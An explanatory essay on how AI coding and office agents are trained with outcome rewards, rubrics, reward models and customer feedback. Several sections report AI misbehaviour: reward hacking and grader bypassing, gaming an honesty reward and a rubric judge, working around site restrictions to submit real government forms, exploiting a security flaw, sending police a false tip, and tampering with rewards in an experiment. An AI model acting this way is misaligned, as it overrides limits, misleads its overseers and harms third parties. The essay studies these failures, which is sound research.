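The most clearly measured habit is persistence. In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 1,952 Python repair tasks, using GRPO and a score for the final result. On SWE-bench Verified, its success rate rose from 53.6% to 58.2%, and its average attempt grew from 79.6 turns (each an action and its result) to 113.5. On SWE-bench Pro, attempts grew from 85.8 turns to 111.6. Much of the extra work was probably unnecessary, because another version of the agent, trained with additional signals, solved more tasks with attempts of about 80 turns.

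Agents trained on the CodeMidas tasks also explored and checked their work more than before. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents that learned from test results alone opened a relevant file before their first edit about 73% of the time. But they ran an average of only 0.75 tests per attempt, so at least a quarter of the attempts included no tests. Wu and colleagues don't report the same figures for the untrained models, so we can't tell from these numbers how much training changed the agents' habits. The models were small, and training stopped each attempt after 40 steps, which may have discouraged checking.

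Scoring only the outcome rewards an agent for recovering from errors, but gives it no reason to avoid mistakes it can fix later.

### Asking, reporting and stopping

DeepSWE's agent had four tools, none of which let it contact a person. When a bug report was vague, the agent could only guess which interpretation would pass the hidden tests. This kind of training gives a model no practice at asking questions. Labs can add simulated users to provide that practice, as OpenAI did in environments where users interrupt the model, but then someone has to decide when a question was worth asking.

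Labs can also reward honest reports, but a model can exploit that reward like any other. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training for its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had been gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. It had also begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks with no mention of a reviewer.

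Restrictions matter when they keep the agent from passing. If a faulty task has no permitted solution, every honest attempt fails, so training on it can teach only cheating. If one attempt in eight gets around the restriction and passes, training reinforces it as strongly as it does the lucky guess at the `kernS` bug.

### One score for hundreds of steps

Giving every step the same credit becomes a bigger problem as attempts get longer. Cui and colleagues point out that even a failing attempt may have found the right file and fixed half the problem. These errors in credit should average out over enough attempts, but in software each attempt takes a lot of compute.

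SWE-MILE gives separate credit to steps that make visible progress. It still uses the final test result, but it also runs the tests after each edit and measures how far the repair has got:

$$\Phi = p - 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[b>0] - 0.5\,b$$

Here $p$ is the share of the initially failing tests that now pass, and $b$ is the share of the initially passing tests that now fail. The middle term subtracts 0.1 if the agent has broken any test. Without it, one broken test among thousands would barely lower the reward.

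Suppose a bug has two failing tests and 50 that should keep passing. An agent makes three edits:

| Edit | Failing tests repaired | Working tests broken | Progress $\Phi$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 50 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 1 of 2 | 5 of 50 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 50 | 1.00 | +0.65 |

Training multiplies each change by 0.2 and adds the product to the advantage the step already has from the final result. The three edits therefore get +0.10, −0.03 and +0.13. These amounts are small compared with the advantage for the outcome, which ranges from −1 to +1, so passing remains the main goal. Earlier steps share the credit or blame for a later change, since a good edit usually depends on a good search. The step just before the change gets 18% of it, and a step ten turns earlier gets about 7%.

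The agent also gets a little credit for finding the files that the human repair changed. Seeing a file's name in search results earns a fifth as much credit as opening the file, and opening it again earns nothing. The agent gains nothing by breaking a test and then repairing it, because the penalty for breaking it cancels the reward for repairing it.

Running the tests this often would slow training if the agent had to wait for the results. SWE-MILE avoids this by repeating each edit in a second container and testing it there while the agent continues. In one training run, each attempt had about four extra test runs, which added only two seconds to the more than five minutes the model took to write it.

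The resulting agent solved 63.8% of SWE-bench Verified in an average of 81.8 turns, compared with 58.2% in 113.5 turns for GRPO. It also did better at writing whole codebases. Its score fell to 60.7% without the credit for test progress and to 62.0% without the credit for finding files. Giving progress too much weight also lowered the scores, which Cui and colleagues attribute to less exploration.

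These gains depend on another advantage of software: tests can measure partial progress as well as final success. If a codebase has 52 relevant tests, a program can count at any point how many pass. A half-written contract has no similar measure unless a lawyer writes criteria for unfinished drafts.

### Learning from attempts that fail

Behavioral Self-Rewarding, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, gets more information from failed attempts by having the model compare them. After the tests have run, the same model reads summaries of two failed attempts at a task and judges which made more useful progress, based on whether the agent searched the right part of the code, gathered evidence and made a plausible edit. For this comparison, the model is given the developers' repair, which it did not have while working on the task.

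For eight failed attempts, the system makes about 20 such comparisons and turns them into rewards between −0.15 and +0.15, so a failed attempt can never score as high as a passing one. These rewards matter most when all eight attempts fail, because ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from them.

The improvement is modest. Qwen3-14B solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified after this training, compared with 32.1% after training on test results alone. The larger Qwen3-32B improved from 34.4% to 35.5%, within the normal variation between evaluation runs. When Wu and colleagues replaced the comparisons with random rewards of the same size, the gain disappeared, so the model's judgements contained useful information. Agents trained this way also ran more tests and opened a relevant file before editing more often, but the differences were only one or two percentage points.

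An earlier method gives the agent help so that it has successes to learn from. In *Agent-RLVR*, Da, Wang and colleagues (2025) let an agent attempt each task and ran the tests on its patch. If the patch failed, the agent got guidance and tried again. *Agent-RLVR* describes several kinds of guidance, including a plan for solving the task and feedback on what went wrong. The tests then scored the new attempts, and training used the results to make the better attempts more likely.

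This raised the success rate of Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct on SWE-bench Verified from 9.4% to 22.4%. A separate reward model, trained partly on the same data, raised it to 27.8%. Both figures compare the trained agent with the original model, so they include any improvement that ordinary training on test results would have produced.

| Method | Source of the extra signal | Before training | Test results only | With the method |
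|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-MILE | Tests and files, checked during the attempt | 53.6% | 58.2% | 63.8% |
| Behavioral Self-Rewarding (Qwen3-14B) | The model's comparison of its own attempts | – | 32.1% | 34.7% |
| Agent-RLVR | Guidance after a failed attempt | 9.4% | – | 22.4% |

The rows use different starting models, so comparing them doesn't show which method is best. In all three methods, the tests ultimately determine whether an attempt succeeded. The methods make it easier for an agent to learn how to pass, but none rewards it for stopping when it should.

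### Software tasks that take weeks

Persistence ought to be most useful on very long tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 20 projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. In one, the agent has to write a C compiler in the programming language Rust, and the grader uses 896 tests to compare the compiler's behaviour with that of an established one. In others, the agent has to build a working copy of Slack or translate Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers. Agents had two to ten hours, depending on the task.

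Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at each project. None succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. They then examined 526 failures from half of the projects, with another model classifying the causes:

| Main cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The submitted code didn't work | 41.6% |
| Time ran out | 31.4% |
| Attempted reward hacking | 15.4% |
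| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its work poorly | 4.0% |

Poor checking contributed to 524 of the 526 failures, many more than the last row suggests. In those cases, better testing could plausibly have revealed the fault before submission. The agents didn't know their time limits, so some timeouts may reflect the benchmark's design more than bad planning.

Many long attempts got stuck in repetition, and one agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, attempts with the least repetition of this kind succeeded 41.9% of the time, compared with 3.2% for those with the most, though repetition may be a symptom of being stuck as well as a cause of failure. Desai and colleagues also compared attempts at the same project and found that the fifth that used the most text passed 8.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the fifth that used the least.

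The agents showed some ability to recover from errors. Between 8% and 13% of their tool calls produced an error, but they rarely repeated exactly the same call afterward. They were better at reacting to error messages than at noticing that they had stopped making progress. We would expect roughly this pattern if training rewards getting past visible obstacles, although the study doesn't compare models before and after training.

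SWE-Marathon's 30% is probably out of date, because newer models have improved on long tasks. The strongest models it tested included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For NL2Repo-Bench, where an agent writes a whole codebase from a description, Cui and colleagues list scores of 75.3 for Claude Opus 5, up from 69.7 for Opus 4.8, and 56.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, up from 50.7 for GPT-5.5. NL2Repo-Bench's projects are smaller than SWE-Marathon's, but the scores show that agents can now write whole codebases.

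### When an agent works around a restriction

The habit of finding a way past obstacles becomes a safety problem when the obstacle is there for a reason. In October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. Claude submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions, according to Southern's summary in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

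The Russian news report *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) describes several cases. In one test, Claude was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, Claude found the real form and submitted it. After a university's computing service returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview used a security flaw in the site to run its calculation anyway. A model also requested an access token through a public page and used it to obtain government data that normally costs money.

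In these cases, Anthropic saw a persistent tendency for the model to look for a workaround when a task was impossible or a tool didn't work, when it should have stopped and reported the problem. This is close to what one would expect pass-or-fail scoring to encourage. Some of the incidents fit less well. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form several times despite an instruction to stop before the final confirmation, because it expected another screen to appear. Claude also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder during a task that involved interacting with random web pages, where it had no restriction to work around.

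The harm was small. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes the company as saying the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

After its August 2026 investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken out of a security evaluation, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Neither that investigation nor Anthropic's October report isolates the training reward as the cause. Anthropic also warned that a model's explanation of its actions does not reliably reveal its motives.

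Other causes are plausible. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents from security tests in which Claude was wrongly told it had no internet access. One fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude may have had good reason at first to think the systems it attacked were simulated. Anthropic also suspects motivated reasoning, meaning that Claude interpreted later evidence of a real connection in a way that let it keep believing this. Security tests also call for persistence and creativity, and evaluators run them thousands of times, so even rare behaviour is likely to appear.

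Large differences between models are another reason to doubt a simple explanation. In SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 submitted a clear attempt to bypass the grader in 26.0% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic both train coding agents with reinforcement learning, so the details of the tasks, the other stages of training and the harness must strongly affect whether an agent cheats.

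### An experiment with faulty training tasks

Anthropic tested one possible cause by training a large model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. It then put the model in simulations based partly on that summer's incidents. The model attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward to get a better score. According to *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues), the version from before this training never carried out unauthorized attacks. The trained model appeared well behaved when a test had no obvious grader and offered no reward for misbehaviour.

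The experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating can make an agent pursue scores in harmful ways, but it doesn't show that pass-or-fail rewards have this effect when the tasks are sound. Anthropic's released models had also gone through extensive reinforcement learning, and none of those it tested misbehaved to the same degree in the simulations. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a plausible risk factor in the real incidents, and Anthropic says it is not the only cause.

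Other experiments have found weaker effects. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, models learned to hack rewards without developing severe misbehaviour elsewhere. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on its own coding environments and found sabotage and other broad misbehaviour. Preventing the hacking or adding varied safety training reduced the misbehaviour in that experiment, so the effect depends on what else the training includes.

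Labs train on so many tasks that it is hard to ensure they are all sound. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10%, including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. After the July incidents, it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI also committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its own incident.

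In a follow-up assessment in September, Anthropic found no single root cause for the incidents, but it did find that biased reasoning had become less common across successive models. The company thinks this is because of better training environments for both reinforcement learning and alignment. If so, labs can reduce the problem without giving up rewards based on checked outcomes.

Anthropic has since added a security puzzle with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. The right response is to give up, which ordinary training on test results never rewards. Labs could use such puzzles to study why models don't give up. They could train two copies of one model with the same pass-or-fail scoring, one on carefully checked tasks and the other on tasks that can be passed by cheating, and then give both the puzzles. If both copies kept trying, the scoring rule itself would be the likely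 cause. If only the second did, faulty tasks would be mainly to blame.

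## Training beyond automatic checks

Cleaner environments make test-based training safer, but they don't help with work that has no tests. Labs can train agents for such work in three ways. They can rely on habits learned from coding to carry over, have a model grade the work against written criteria, or use customers' reactions as the reward.

### From code to other work

Two Chinese labs trained models on large numbers of coding tasks, tested them on other work, and got opposite results. Xiaomi ran reinforcement learning in about 120,000 code environments. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the model also improved at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning.

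*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on code and web search alone did not raise scores on three benchmarks in which agents help simulated customers or operate other programs through standard connectors. Training on 4,417 general tasks did raise them. An AI agent wrote both the tasks and the programs that check the answers. In one task, the model has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and the budget for meals on the second day depends on the price of the hotel. Finding a plan that meets these constraints is hard. A program can easily check whether a plan meets them, but not whether the traveller would enjoy the trip.

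Several differences could explain the conflict. Xiaomi used about five times as many code tasks as DeepSeek lists for V3.2. DeepSeek's code-and-search model was a separate version, so other parts of its training may have affected the comparison. The starting model also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that after two models received identical training in mathematics, their performance on many other tasks changed in opposite directions.

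Smaller projects give clearer before-and-after scores. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) has the cleanest design. It trained one copy of the same model in each of five simple environments, none of which involved programming, and then tested every copy in all five. Copies of a 7-billion-parameter model gained 15 to 65 points in the environment they had trained in, but only 3.4 points on average in the others.

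*ReTerm* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on terminal tasks, with extra practice at continuing from the model's own failed attempts. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) trained a much larger model on 1,700 coding and terminal tasks. An earlier paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), tested transfer in the reverse direction, with 363 training tasks that involved documents, calendars, browsers and some command-line work, but no software engineering.

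| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | Spreadsheets | 37.8% | 48.8% |
| Terminal tasks | AIME 2025, a mathematics contest | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Coding and terminal tasks | SWE-Marathon's very long projects | 5% | 25% |
| Office tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Answering questions with a search engine | A simulated web shop | 28.6 | 47.1 |
| BabyAI, a simple grid world | A simulated web shop | 28.6 | 10.3 |

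The gains on small tests are less certain than they look, since the rise on SWE-Marathon is from one to five of 20 projects. The drop in the bottom row shows that training can also lower performance. BabyAI gives the agent a list of the available actions at every step, and the model had come to depend on that list.

Reinforcement learning may not explain all of the improvement either. ReTerm's model first imitated recorded sessions, and the office model imitated 3,000 successful sessions by a stronger model. The model trained on 1,700 coding tasks learned from rewards alone, but it improved only at coding and terminal work. The models in the bottom two rows also learned from rewards alone, but their training involved no code.

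The office experiment suggests that working habits carry over to software tasks. After training, the model ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts at SWE-bench Pro, up from 37.5%, although nobody had trained it on software tests. It also added an average of about 112 lines of code per attempt, down from about 416. Mehta and colleagues describe what their coding model learned as "a way of finishing work". Before training, it typically failed by a small margin, and on one benchmark of new software features its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested change. Training taught it to cover the whole request, and it needed fewer steps to do so.

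*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the difference between skills, such as writing a correct search command, and behaviours, such as inspecting the environment before acting or abandoning an approach that keeps failing. According to the paper, models learn most skills from existing text and recorded sessions, while reinforcement learning shapes the behaviours that combine them. When the researchers used records of attempts to predict which had succeeded, behaviours scored 0.74 and the presence of particular skills about 0.55, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a correlation, so some of the behaviours may be signs that an attempt is going well rather than causes of success.

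If this account is right, training an agent on code will teach it to check a contract before handing it over but won't teach it more law. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) reports a case study that fits this prediction. A coding agent was given practical tasks in a business management system. It completed simple tasks reliably but failed at complex ones, where it had to connect business rules with the code it was writing.

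All the tests in the table have automatic checks, such as an answer key or an inspection of the final result. They show that some skills carry over to tasks a model hasn't practised, but the claim about reach concerns tasks that no program can check. None of these studies tested that claim directly, which would require training one of two copies of a model on code and having experts compare contracts or research plans by both without knowing which copy wrote them.

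Two striking results from late 2026 also leave the question open. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design proteins, and laboratory tests showed evidence of binding across five targets. Artificial Analysis, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 test episodes with a simulated robot. Both results would be good evidence of transfer if the models had trained mostly on code, but outsiders don't know what they trained on. Specialized biology models also helped with the proteins, and both laboratory binding and robot tasks are fairly easy to check.

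### Scoring work against a rubric

Where no test exists, a lab can have experts write a rubric and have a model grade answers against it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed using rubrics written for each question as the reward in reinforcement learning. In medicine, models trained with the best version of this method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained with a judge that gave each answer a single overall rating. Rubrics also helped smaller judging models, probably because narrow questions are easier to answer than broad ones.

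*Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) gives a rule for adding up the verdicts. Each criterion has a weight of 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3, depending on its importance. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets, minus penalties for specified mistakes, and it can't fall below zero. In simplified form:

$$R = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i - \sum_j p_j m_j}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

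Here $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$, which has weight $w_i$, and $m_j$ is 1 if it makes mistake $j$, which has penalty $p_j$. Suppose that a model writes three memos on the maximum liability of an oil tanker company, and a lawyer has supplied four criteria and one penalty:

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct limit | 1.0 | Yes | No | No |
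| Explains when the limit doesn't apply | 0.6 | No | Yes | No |
| Uses the ship's correct tonnage | 0.6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Names the relevant section of the law | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relies on a repealed version of the law | −0.6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.76** | **0.36** | **0** |

The positive weights add up to 2.5, so Memo A scores 1.9/2.5. No memo meets every criterion, so a pass-or-fail grader would give all three zero, and the model would learn nothing from them. With the rubric, the memos' GRPO advantages are +1.25, −0.04 and −1.20.

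The result depends heavily on the judge. If Memo B's confident wording leads the judge to accept the wrong limit, its reward rises to 0.76, the same as Memo A's. Both then get an advantage of +0.71, and training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right one. A lawyer with the correct answer at hand wouldn't make that mistake, but a lab can't hire lawyers to read millions of memos.

### Results outside code

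Training with rubrics has improved models' performance. One of the largest gains came from Mercor's training run in corporate law, though the company sells such tasks and the model still scored below 30%. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained a model on long conversations in which the user adds and revises requirements. Programs checked the criteria they could, such as the number of paragraphs. A judging model checked the rest, such as whether a reply avoided shellfish because of an allergy the user had mentioned earlier. The model received a reward only if it met every criterion. Its score on MultiChallenge, an outside test of such conversations, rose from 31.1 to 55.8.

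Office work requires a judge that can look at finished files. *Agent-R²* (2026) trained a small model to produce such files and used a judging model to compare them with a reference version. A judge that used tools to examine the files itself would have been more thorough, but it was too slow for training. Labs must therefore choose between judging each attempt carefully and grading more attempts, much as the DeepSWE team did when it cut the time limit for tests.

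The long-document project tested its model on 220 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional work. GPT-5.4 Mini judged the results, as it had judged the model's attempts during training. A better score could therefore be partly due to the model learning to produce what GPT-5.4 Mini rates highly. The GDPval figures reported for leading models are more convincing because human experts made the comparisons, but outsiders don't know which kinds of training produced those models.

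Rubrics also work well alongside automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which combining the two worked better than using either alone. In mathematics, for example, a rubric can penalize a correct answer that relies on a faulty step.

### How models game a judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

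$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

The first term is the real quality of the work, $B$ is the judge's bias, and $\epsilon$ is random error. Random errors mostly cancel out over many attempts, but bias always favours the same features, so training can raise the score by teaching the model to add more of those features. Known biases include preferences for long answers, flattery, and statements that the work is correct. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have seen models add long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge.

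A badly written rubric can teach a model bad habits even when the judge is accurate. When the Rufus-Air project added about ten criteria per task for optional content, the model wrote long, repetitive answers that covered as many of them as possible. When the criteria covered only what an answer must contain, its answers became shorter during training. A subtler problem is that a rubric can reflect experts' blind spots. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) warns that a rubric can spread the biases of a few specialists to everything the model later does.

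Researchers can detect some of this gaming with a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scored the model every 20 training steps, once with the judge used in training and once with a stronger model from a different family. If the gap between their scores keeps growing, the model is learning to game the training judge. The stronger judge can also be wrong, so this method won't catch tricks that fool both judges.

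*Rubric Dropout* also hides a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that the model never trains against the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. These defences resemble the hidden tests and reviewing agents that labs use in software. But a software reviewer can run the program to settle a dispute, whereas two lawyers may disagree about a memo even after reading it closely.

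### A reward model that reads patches

A lab can also train a reward model to predict whether an attempt succeeded, even for software. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes one that reads the full record of a coding agent's attempt and estimates the probability that the patch is correct, without running anything. It can therefore score an attempt at a project that has no tests and distinguish between two patches that both fail.

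Shum and colleagues added this score, between 0 and 1, to the test result. A patch that resolved the issue got 1 plus the score, a finished patch that failed got only the score, and an unfinished attempt lost 0.5. An agent trained with this combination solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone.

The results on other benchmarks show how well the reward model works by itself:

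| Reward during training | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Tests only | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| SWE-RM only | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| A poorly calibrated reward model | 21.0% | 15.0% |

SWE-RM alone was about as good as the tests on these benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it helped the agent learn faster at first but was less effective later in training, probably because SWE-RM's mistakes began to matter.

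The bottom row shows how easily a learned grader, or reward model, can fail. A reward model is well calibrated if about 90% of the patches it rates 0.9 are correct. In an early experiment, Shum and colleagues compared two reward models that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts. One supported steady learning, but the other made training collapse because it often scored wrong patches high and correct ones low. A lab that chose a grader by how well it picks the best attempt could easily choose one that makes training collapse.

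Software training with SWE-RM still depends on tests, because the model learned from recorded attempts that tests had marked as successes or failures. Its developers found that training on more than 20,000 examples generally improved its ability to choose among many attempts, while training on fewer than 5,000 could make its choices worse as the number of attempts grew. Tests can label software attempts automatically, but in law a person has to write the labels. If a lawyer took an hour to judge each of 20,000 attempts, at Mercor's example rate of $150 an hour, the labels would cost $3 million. A large lab could afford that, but it would have to pay again if the model later learned tricks that the original examples didn't include.

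### Customers as graders

DeepSWE's training environment contained a codebase and tests but no user. Cursor includes real users by training its coding model, Composer, on what happens when customers use it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the method in March 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, arguing that a lab can simulate a programmer's computer much more easily than it can simulate the programmer. The lab still has to simulate the computer carefully. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment.

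Cursor releases a version of Composer to customers and records how they respond to its work. It turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, updates the model, and runs the new version through its usual tests to catch any decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so customers can get several new versions in a day. In a live comparison, edits by the new version of Composer 1.5 were 2.28% more likely to stay in the customer's code, and customers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

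Those gains are small, but they are in qualities that hidden tests don't measure. A customer may reject a working patch because it is hard to read or changes more than they asked for. Cursor doesn't need to write a rubric for these qualities, since the customer's reaction already reflects them.

Composer also gamed the reward. At first, Cursor discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

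Jackson and colleagues argue that customers are harder to fool than a simulated grader because they are trying to get real work done. This is true of broken tool calls, which people notice immediately, but less true of a security flaw that stays hidden for months, since a customer who keeps the faulty code rewards the model for it. Most feedback currently arrives within an hour of an edit, too soon to show whether a design was good. Cursor also can't reset a customer and observe eight independent reactions to the same request. The signal is noisy, so the company needs large batches of interactions to make progress.

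When the reward comes from how customers use a product, verifiability is harder to separate from customer demand. A program can check whether an edit is still in the code, so the reward is automatic, but it depends on a customer's decision to keep the edit. A company with more customers gets more graded attempts. If progress depends on checks multiplied by demand, as in Karpathy's rough formula, demand counts twice here because it also improves the check.

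Learning from users' reactions can help explain why an early lead in coding agents lasts. It can't explain how the first useful ones arose, because a company needs an agent that people are willing to use before it can learn from their reactions. Cursor still describes simulated environments as the main way to train coding models. The same method should work for other professions once they have a popular agent. A legal assistant could learn from which clauses lawyers keep, but what lawyers accept may differ from what protects the client in court.

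### A higher price, and sometimes a delay

Training can succeed without fully automatic checks. Models have improved at law, medicine and difficult conversations with rewards that no program could compute alone, and skills learned on one kind of task sometimes help with another. But most of these successes involve single answers or fairly short tasks. No one has yet refuted the weaker claim that long, difficult agentic work needs automatic checks before it becomes reliable. The clearest counterexample would be an agent trained mainly with rubrics that carried out multi-day legal or research projects as dependably as the best agents now fix software.

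For most professional work, the limit on training seems to be its higher cost. A lab has to pay experts to write the criteria and a judge to read each attempt, then keep fixing both as training exposes their weaknesses. Some of the money also goes to training that teaches the model the wrong behavior. These costs should fall as judging models improve, and labs already pay them where demand is strong. If cost is the main obstacle, agents should continue to catch up in law and office work as spending rises.

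Money helps less when it takes years to learn whether a decision was right, as it can with a software architecture or a contract. A lab can train on old cases whose outcomes are known, but it can't replay them with a different contract to see what would have changed. It can also pay experts to predict the outcome, but then the agent learns their predictions, including their mistakes. The lack of a quick check therefore delays training in such work, unless habits learned on other tasks turn out to be enough.
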